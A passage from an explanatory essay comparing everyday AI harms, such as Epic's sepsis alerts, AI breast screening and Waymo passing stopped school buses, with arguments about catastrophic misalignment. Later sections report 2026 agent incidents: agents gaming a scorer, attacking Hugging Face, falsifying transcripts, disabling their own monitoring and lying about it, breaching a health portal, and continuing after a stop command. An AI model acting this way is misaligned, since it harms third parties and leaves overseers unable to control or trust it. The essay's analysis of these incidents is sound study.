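Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, so distribution shift probably explains only part of the gap. The shift is clearer in a second study, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). As the pandemic began, these hospitals postponed planned operations and their patient numbers fell by 35%. Alerts still rose by 43%, because the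 remaining patients were sicker and COVID-19 can look like sepsis.

Tests of a prediction model need to consider when it makes its predictions as well as how accurate they are. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested Epic's sepsis model on about 77,000 patients. When scores from the whole hospital stay were counted, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the apparent accuracy therefore came from records of what doctors already suspected.

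Epic overhauled the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company changed the definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Local training should reduce distribution shift, but it also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence of how the model will perform at another, which will be running a different version.

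A weak model can still be useful if staff have a good way to respond to it. In a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 patients to usual care or to care in which doctors and a pharmacist saw the Epic model's warnings. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3.0 hours without. No one could have predicted that difference from Epic's accuracy figure or the one from Michigan.

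### A trial of the whole screening process

The strongest evidence on AI in breast screening comes from a Swedish trial that likewise tested people and software together. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk, marked suspicious areas, and sent most examinations to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

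| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the trial, cancer screening with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and interim results had shown that it cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The radiologists were using the software on real patients, so if they had started to accept whatever it scored as safe without checking, the harm would have counted against the AI group.

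Cancers diagnosed between screenings are the hardest test, because they include the ones that screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain the difference. The trial met its goal of showing that the AI process was not much worse on this measure.

The 80.5% figure needs some care. AI screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed before the next screening. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused illness. Finding out whether earlier detection saves lives would take many more years. The trial also covered only one part of Sweden and one company's software, so a country with older machines or less experienced radiologists would need to run its own check.

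### Predicted harms and recorded harms

Few products get a trial like that. Most developers just write down what they think might go wrong. Two studies help show how well these predictions match the harms people later report.

For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards as they stood in July 2024. Developers attach these cards to describe the models they share on the site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive content, most of them being unfilled templates. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, often in text copied from another card. The researchers used a language model to sort these mentions and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database into the same seven categories, then compared the two sets.

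| Category | Developers' stated risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

The gap between the risks developers stated and the incidents that occurred is widest for malicious use, which developers rarely mentioned. The two match more closely for unintended harms. Excluding malicious use, discrimination makes up about 46% of stated risks and 35% of incidents, and system failures make up about 39% and 31%. Developers still seem to underrate privacy and overreliance. Researchers overrated overreliance, which accounts for 7% of the risks in the academic literature that Rao and colleagues also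 examined.

This comparison measures what developers pay attention to more than how well they predict harms. Most models on Hugging Face have nothing to do with the incidents in the database, copied warnings are counted every time they appear, and the incidents included depend on what journalists choose to report. Some warnings, such as "makes mistakes", would fit almost anything. A proper test would compare the risks stated for one product with what happened to the people who used it.

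*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the October 2026 study of children, starts from the harms. Its 1,331 incidents come from three public collections, with 86% from the OECD's monitor. Each had to involve AI materially, affect at least one person under 18, and come with enough detail to label both the harm and its main cause. The causes were:

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
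| How people deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of personal data | 59 | 4% |

Testing a model alone can miss harms that arise when it is used. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector wrongly identified a student's bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. A laboratory test could have measured how often the detector makes that mistake, but the danger came from sending armed officers before anyone had confirmed the alert. Similarly, a developer may check each of a companion chatbot's replies separately and find nothing wrong, while a child grows dependent on the chatbot over several months.

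However, the study's title goes further than its evidence. The researchers ran no benchmarks and did not check which of these products had passed any. They also treat their figures for causes as provisional because coders often disagreed, for example over whether misuse was malicious or merely improper. Testing can also catch some deployment failures. The researchers class Snapchat's chatbot as a deployment failure because it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, but a *Washington Post* journalist discovered this through a test that Snapchat could have run before release.

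### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses and then drove on while children were still getting on or off.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software update deployed widely that September. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and the software could now treat a car waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus and move it. The two functions were each reasonable but interacted badly, as Perrow and Leveson both describe.

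Monitoring worked in part. Waymo's own checks detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and drove past a stopped school bus. In October its engineers noticed that such cases were becoming more frequent and found the cause. By then, media reports had prompted the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, to open an investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It said no collisions had occurred.

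Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) counted 19 illegal passes by the company's cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. One car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

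Five of the 19 illegal passes of school buses happened after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in December, and that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24.

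At least one of the later passes had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five human drivers passed the same bus. The Waymo could have passed the bus even if the November fix had completely corrected the original fault.

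On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after the software fix (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). It has not concluded that the fix failed, and it is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

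### What a working fix has to show

Having most of the incidents after the fix sounds damning, but the faulty software was on the road for only about two months and the query came almost a year later. Suppose the cars met 3,000 stopped buses a week, and passed 20 illegally in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it:

$$\frac{20}{27{,}000} = 0.74 \text{ per } 1{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{30}{105{,}000} = 0.29 \text{ per } 1{,}000$$

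Most of the incidents would have come after the fix even with a 61% drop in the rate. It is not publicly known whether the real rate fell. Austin's count rose by five between 20 November and mid-January, a period of perhaps five school weeks excluding holidays. At the old rate, the expected rise was seven or eight. Even if the rate hadn't changed, there was about a one in four chance of five or fewer incidents, so those weeks can't show whether the fix helped.

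To be considered effective, a fix should first stop the original fault when engineers replay the encounters that triggered it. The rate of illegal passes per bus encounter should then fall by more than chance can explain, with the same level of camera monitoring as before. The company also has to explain any remaining incidents and check that the new software hasn't introduced another fault, since an update caused the original one.

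None of this would take long to measure. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week (EVMagz). At the invented rate of 0.74 passes per 1,000 encounters, about 4,000 encounters in a row without a pass would be enough to show an improvement, and the cars would have that many in a week or two. By contrast, showing that a fleet causes fewer deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles or more. Outsiders don't have the number of encounters or passes, but Waymo could publish both.

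The absence of citations since March is encouraging, especially in Austin, where every bus has a camera. But the first known case never led to a citation. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded cases are a small fraction of the total, because buses in many places have no cameras.

Waymo's chief safety officer also said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). That could be true. Austin records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or roughly 190 per school week, so Waymo's 1.5 a week was about 0.8% of the total. Its cars were doing better than other drivers only if they made up more than 0.8% of the traffic that met stopped buses, and neither the district nor the company has published that share.

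### Harms that a firm's own monitoring cannot detect

A firm's monitoring relies largely on what its system records, which can include the system's own mistakes. If a car wrongly decides that a bus has no active signals, its log may show an ordinary drive past a parked vehicle. The log for 12 January would have shown a human confirming that it was safe to go. The cameras on Austin's buses were useful because they belonged to someone other than the firm and did not rely on its system's records.

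Other harms happen after the system has finished its work. A woman whose cancer the software missed goes home with a negative result and may not be diagnosed until a year later, at another clinic. The Swedish researchers could count such cancers because they followed up the women in both groups. A company that only sells the software would not normally hear of them.

Some people harmed by a product never use it. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, boys used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls in their school, and the girls had no account through which to complain. That was misuse, but unintended harms can also affect people without an account, such as a pedestrian injured by a car that swerved to avoid a delivery robot and drove on.

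Harm can also go unnoticed because each firm sees only a small part of it. If 50 employers use the same hiring program and it rejects the same woman 50 times for a career gap, each employer's records show one unsuccessful applicant. The developer might be able to add up the rejections if its contracts allow it to combine customers' data, but it would still not know if she had stopped looking for work.

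## How these harms compare with catastrophic misalignment

Waymo could update its cars after they drove past stopped school buses, because nobody had been hurt and the company still controlled the software. Both conditions might be absent in a case of catastrophic misalignment, which could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control. No such event has happened, and researchers disagree about whether past harms are any guide to it.

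| | Unintended harms so far | Catastrophic misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Malfunctions, bad specifications, unsuitable settings, failed cooperation between people and machines | A very capable system pursues unintended aims, and people fail to stop it |
| Scale | From one person to many thousands | Much or all of humanity |
| Reversibility | Often permanent for the victim, but others can usually correct the system | Little or no chance of correction afterwards |
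| Who is harmed | Some groups much more than others | Almost everyone, including people who never used AI |
| Past frequency | Gives a rate where exposure is known | No cases |

Death in a car crash is as irreversible for the victim as death in a global catastrophe, but ordinary accidents leave other people able to respond. Uber changed its crews and its braking after the Tempe crash, and Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions, although it could not undo the years people had spent in prison. After a permanent loss of human control, regulators could not recall the system.

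Ordinary harms also fall unevenly, often on people the developers overlooked, such as very sick patients whose past care had cost little. Someone whose steady employment record leaves them little to fear from hiring software may worry more about a catastrophe, while an applicant the software keeps rejecting may have the opposite priorities.

### Estimates without a track record

An insurer can predict next year's robotaxi injuries from this year's, because the cars and streets change fairly slowly. Nobody can predict catastrophic misalignment this way. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year, by the formula used earlier for fatal crashes. That limit also holds only if the risk is constant, and the systems of ten years ago could not have caused such a catastrophe. Some catastrophes would leave no survivors, so anyone alive to check the record would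 find none of these in it, even if the risk had been high.

People rely on judgment to compare these harms with catastrophic misalignment. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Experts disagree about which risks are most concerning. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most popular choice, picked by 26.8% of experts, and 21.6% picked dangerous capabilities. If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5% would have picked each risk on average.

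*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of "doomsday" talk, defends the risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of eight million deaths. But people can imagine any number of catastrophes, and the principle doesn't show which of them have a probability as high as 0.1%, so each one needs its own argument that it is that likely.

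### The argument for catastrophic risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes the usual argument, which owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It can be set out as four premises:

1. Developers will build AI systems capable enough to overpower humanity.
2. At least one of these systems will have aims that its developers did not intend.
3. That system will resist correction.
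4. Safeguards will fail to stop it.

Several companies are openly trying to build systems that outperform people at most work, and no known law of nature limits AI to human ability. But outperforming people at work would not necessarily enable a system to overpower them. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* stresses the physical limits that a rogue system would have to overcome. For example, it would need electricity and working hardware, which people now supply. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues still expect capabilities to improve quickly, so this evidence is more relevant to when such systems might arrive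 than to whether they will. A system might also need only one extreme ability, such as designing pathogens, to cause mass death.

The premise about aims relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. The thesis implies that a capable system could have disastrous goals, but not that anyone is likely to build one. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whose critique Kasirzadeh cites, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Orthogonality is plausible if intelligence is skill at achieving a given goal. But the machine is supposed to outwit humanity through general intelligence, which might include the ability to question its goals.

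In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more practical objection to the paperclip story. A system that took its instructions that literally would fail at minor tasks first, so nobody would trust it with important ones. This is a good reply to that story, but a weaker one to the possibility that a system interprets its instructions correctly and pursues something else. Developers can reward only what they can measure, so a system may learn to aim at the measurement instead of what they intended.

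On Bostrom's account, resistance to correction follows from instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals share some useful sub-goals. A machine built to make paperclips cannot make any once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent this, even without malice. The strength of that reason depends on the goal. An agent with an hour to tidy a spreadsheet gains nothing from running for a year, and developers can train systems to stop when asked. Resistance is more plausible in systems with long-term, open-ended goals. Companies also have commercial reasons to build these, since an agent that can run a project for months is worth more than one that tidies spreadsheets.

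Developers can guard against a system whose aims they don't trust by restricting its access, monitoring it and shutting it down. Suppose a dangerous action succeeds only if the monitoring and the access restrictions both fail, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the action succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If one weakness defeats both safeguards, the figure could be close to one in 100. Engineers face this problem in ordinary accidents, as when a single power cut disables both a pump and its backup. A capable misaligned system adds a further risk because it might search for such a weakness.

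All four premises must hold, so modest disagreements about each produce a huge disagreement about the conclusion. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the total is 41%. The same calculation with lower figures gives very different answers:

$$0.8^4 = 0.41 \qquad 0.5^4 = 0.06 \qquad 0.2^4 = 0.002$$

The inputs are guesses, and their product covers only one route to catastrophe. The calculation is mainly useful for helping two people find out which premise they disagree about.

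### The same mechanisms at a larger scale

One view is that ordinary accidents and catastrophic misalignment are continuous, because they share mechanisms and differ mainly in how much power the system has. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and described five research problems. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) illustrates some of them with a cleaning robot. Cases from the preceding sections fit all five:

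| Problem | Meaning | A similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The system disturbs things unrelated to its goal, like a robot that knocks over a vase to clean faster | Warehouse robots that speed up the work and increase strains |
| Reward hacking | It satisfies the letter of its objective but not the purpose | AI systems that got better at convincing evaluators, but no better at being correct |
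| Scalable supervision | People cannot afford to check every decision | A clerk who approves 400 tampering letters a day |
| Safe exploration | It does something dangerous while learning, like putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Uber's tests on public roads |
| Distributional shift | It makes bad decisions outside the conditions of its training | Epic's sepsis alerts during the pandemic |

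If the continuity view is right, work on today's bad proxies also helps prevent catastrophe. On that view, a developer that cannot stop a chatbot from flattering its users has little reason to expect success with a more powerful system.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of these problems with real cases and found that the technical descriptions missed much of what went wrong. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. He could have overridden the car at any time, a safety feature that researchers call interruptibility, but he did not. The NTSB listed over-reliance on automation among the causes. A cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million on an advisory system based on IBM's Watson, which relied on guidelines and journal articles because privacy laws prevented it from using patient records.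 Its advice was often too general to be useful, and the project ended before any doctor was confident enough to use it on patients.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety researchers focus too much on what developers control and too readily assume that developers mean well. They chose their cases to fit the categories, so the cases cannot show how often organisational failings matter. They also call Uber's inadequate safety culture the official cause of the Tempe crash, although the NTSB listed the company's failings only as contributing factors.

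Their critique may even strengthen the case for continuity, because a careless organisation could mishandle a powerful system just as it mishandles a weak one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly argues from earlier disasters that better models, benchmarks and audits cannot make AI safe by themselves, because safety also depends on the organisations and incentives around the technology.

### No second attempt

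Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that catastrophic misalignment is a different kind of problem because people could not learn from failure. In their view, developers can test their methods only before an AI system is able to overpower humanity, but those methods have to work on the first attempt once it is able to. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs. They want governments to stop the development of such systems worldwide.

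Tests before release can already mislead, as they did for Epic's sepsis model, and with a more capable system they could also mislead for a different reason. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes the worry that a misaligned model might pass every behavioural test while pursuing the wrong goal.

The discontinuity view is strongest if the change from "before" to "after" is abrupt. If abilities instead grow unevenly, a system might try to deceive its developer while it is still bad at hiding it, and people could learn from that. Noema predicts many such checkpoints. But a checkpoint helps only if developers notice and act on the warning, and if a fix that works on one system also works on a more capable one. Researchers can test whether a fix carries over by applying it to successive generations of models, but they cannot safely test the step to a system that could overpower them.

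### Many smaller harms

Kasirzadeh calls the scenarios of Bostrom and Yudkowsky "decisive" and proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes permanent collapse. In this account, a fault in one system, such as a trading program, spreads to systems that depend on it and grows as they build on the faulty output, until some part of society reaches a threshold and changes abruptly.

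Her illustration is set in 2040, when AI-driven manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance and mass unemployment have already eroded trust. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too busy with their own crises to prevent regional conflicts from becoming larger wars.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, citing the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. She answers the objection that accumulating harms are too complex to predict by saying that this complexity is realistic, and she calls for simulations and for monitoring that could detect early warnings. Until someone develops these,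 nobody can tell how close any threshold is.

Accumulation leads to collapse only if the harms also damage society's ability to repair itself. Suppose AI causes 2 units of damage a year and society repairs 20% of the existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 10 units, because 20% of 10 is 2. If the damage weakens courts, newspapers and regulators so much that they repair only 5% a year, it levels off at 40 units. A wrongly shattered bus shelter probably doesn't weaken society's ability to repair damage. Horizon might have, since it led courts to convict innocent people, but the courts and Parliament eventually corrected this.

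Kasirzadeh's scenario also depends heavily on deliberate misuse, including cyberattacks and bioterrorism, so it is not simply an extension of unintended harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest claim that harms from existing systems may worsen other existential risks, and leaves the likelihoods to future research. Some experts share this concern. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

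### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They think it may transform society, but that people and institutions will determine how fast. They argue that safety-critical fields adopt AI decades after its invention, partly because complex models are hard to test for every situation, and they cite Epic's sepsis model as an example. That example also counts against their argument, because hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had published a large test of it.

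In their November 2026 article, Kapoor and colleagues say that protection against AI risks needs many defences besides alignment, and they consider resilience the most neglected. An organisation with well-maintained software and offline backups, for example, is harder to damage and recovers sooner, whether the attacker is a criminal or a misaligned agent. It can therefore justify the expense of these measures without settling how likely misalignment is. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, had already acknowledged in 2025 that their original essay should have said more clearly that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as potentially catastrophic ones. Some individual harms need other remedies, though, since backups don't help an applicant whom a biased program has rejected.

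The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it adequately without aligning it. Much of this disagreement is about how large the gap in ability between AI systems and their human overseers could become. Layers of ordinary security may be enough if the gap stays small, but defences designed and tested against weaker systems may all fail together if it becomes very large.

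### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave the early explanation that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

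Much of this looks like an accident. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The score was a proxy for hacking skill, and the isolation failed. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* describes the operation as reward hacking, one of the five problems from 2016. When the agents tried to falsify records of their actions, their target was the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

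There is also strong evidence of misalignment. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their task. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some small-scale falsified output. The incident therefore fits even Shah and colleagues' narrow definition of misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It was also an accident, because nobody at OpenAI was trying to attack Hugging Face.

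The agents' behaviour partly supports instrumental convergence. They sought wider access and ways around the checks on them, as the idea predicts. But some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to get information for the group, so the agents did not consistently preserve themselves. The attack faded partly because many runs ended, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators had identified. We can therefore infer little from this about how the agents would have responded to an attempt to shut them down.

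Both sides of the dispute about learning from failure can cite the break-in. It was a serious failure that people survived and could study. But according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so the company either noticed this warning and did too little about it, or its monitoring missed it. The break-in is also some evidence against the view that slow adoption will give society time to prepare. The agents were still in a developer's own test when they attacked another company, so slower adoption by customers could not have delayed the attack.

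Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI on their investigation and depended on the company for transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. They did not assess its safeguards or planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they said nothing it removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also relied on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced the agents' behaviour.

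### Other agent incidents in 2026

The earliest of these incidents was also the smallest. Atherton lists a February case in which OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run on their own computers, reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite her commands to stop. Yue suggested that the agent had condensed its record of their conversation because her inbox was so large, and had lost her instruction to check with her before acting.

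That would be a malfunction rather than resistance to correction. It explains why the agent began deleting emails, but explains less well why it continued after Yue objected. An agent that reads new messages only between batches of work could also continue without trying to resist. To show resistance, investigators would need evidence that the agent had processed the command and then worked around it. The immediate danger to Yue's emails was the same in either case, but the right repair depends on the cause. A separate stop button would help with a lost message but might not stop an agent that was trying to avoid it.

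In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The agent may have misjudged what it was allowed to do, or it may have recognised a restriction and gone round it. Telling these apart requires knowing the agent's instructions and its reasoning at the time. The three-month delay is a separate failure by people, of the kind that Raji and Dobbe say technical accounts neglect.

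By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. This figure can't be turned into a rate, because it was given without the number of agents or tasks, and OpenAI chose which cases to publish. Later that month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

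OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, but that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agent pushed too hard to finish its task. The vague instructions support the view that this was an accident. The false denial is better evidence of misalignment, although language models also make false statements about their own actions by mistake. Even an agent with harmless aims becomes more dangerous if it removes the monitoring that would reveal its errors.

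None of these incidents was catastrophic. They are evidence for parts of the argument that misalignment could be catastrophic, mainly that agents can pursue a proxy goal against their developer's wishes and that ordinary safeguards can fail. They provide much less evidence that an agent would seek lasting power.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate what "motives" lay behind the most serious ones and how training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or review these investigations. Mandatory reports will not be enough, because laws such as California's SB 53 cover deception only when it materially increases catastrophic risk.

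### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics argue that attention to catastrophic misalignment comes at the expense of people whom AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi tested one version of this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants from the United States and 1,500 from Britain.

The researchers showed each treatment group five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

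The headlines about existential risk worked as intended. They raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Compared with the control group, they changed as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
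|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment allows for the many hypotheses tested. Only one of the seven results supports the distraction hypothesis. In the second study, participants who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

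The third study did not repeat that result. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall of 0.42. The two studies differed in ways that might matter. Half of the participants in the second were British, and each rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, while participants in the third rated every statement. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, but "do not distract" in their title is a little stronger than their results. In all groups of the third study, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

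The experiments measured opinions after people read a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. The main ratings also let participants worry more about one danger without worrying less about another. A regulator with 20 inspectors must choose, because an inspector who spends the week on catastrophic risk cannot spend it auditing hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

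To show that talk of catastrophe caused institutions to neglect present harms, researchers would need more evidence than that both attracted attention at the same time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that such talk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, and that faster development then made more people worry about existential risk. Researchers could look for neglect by tracking budgets and staff. If a funder started a programme on catastrophic risk, for example, they could check whether its spending on discrimination or workplace injuries fell compared with that of similar funders without one.
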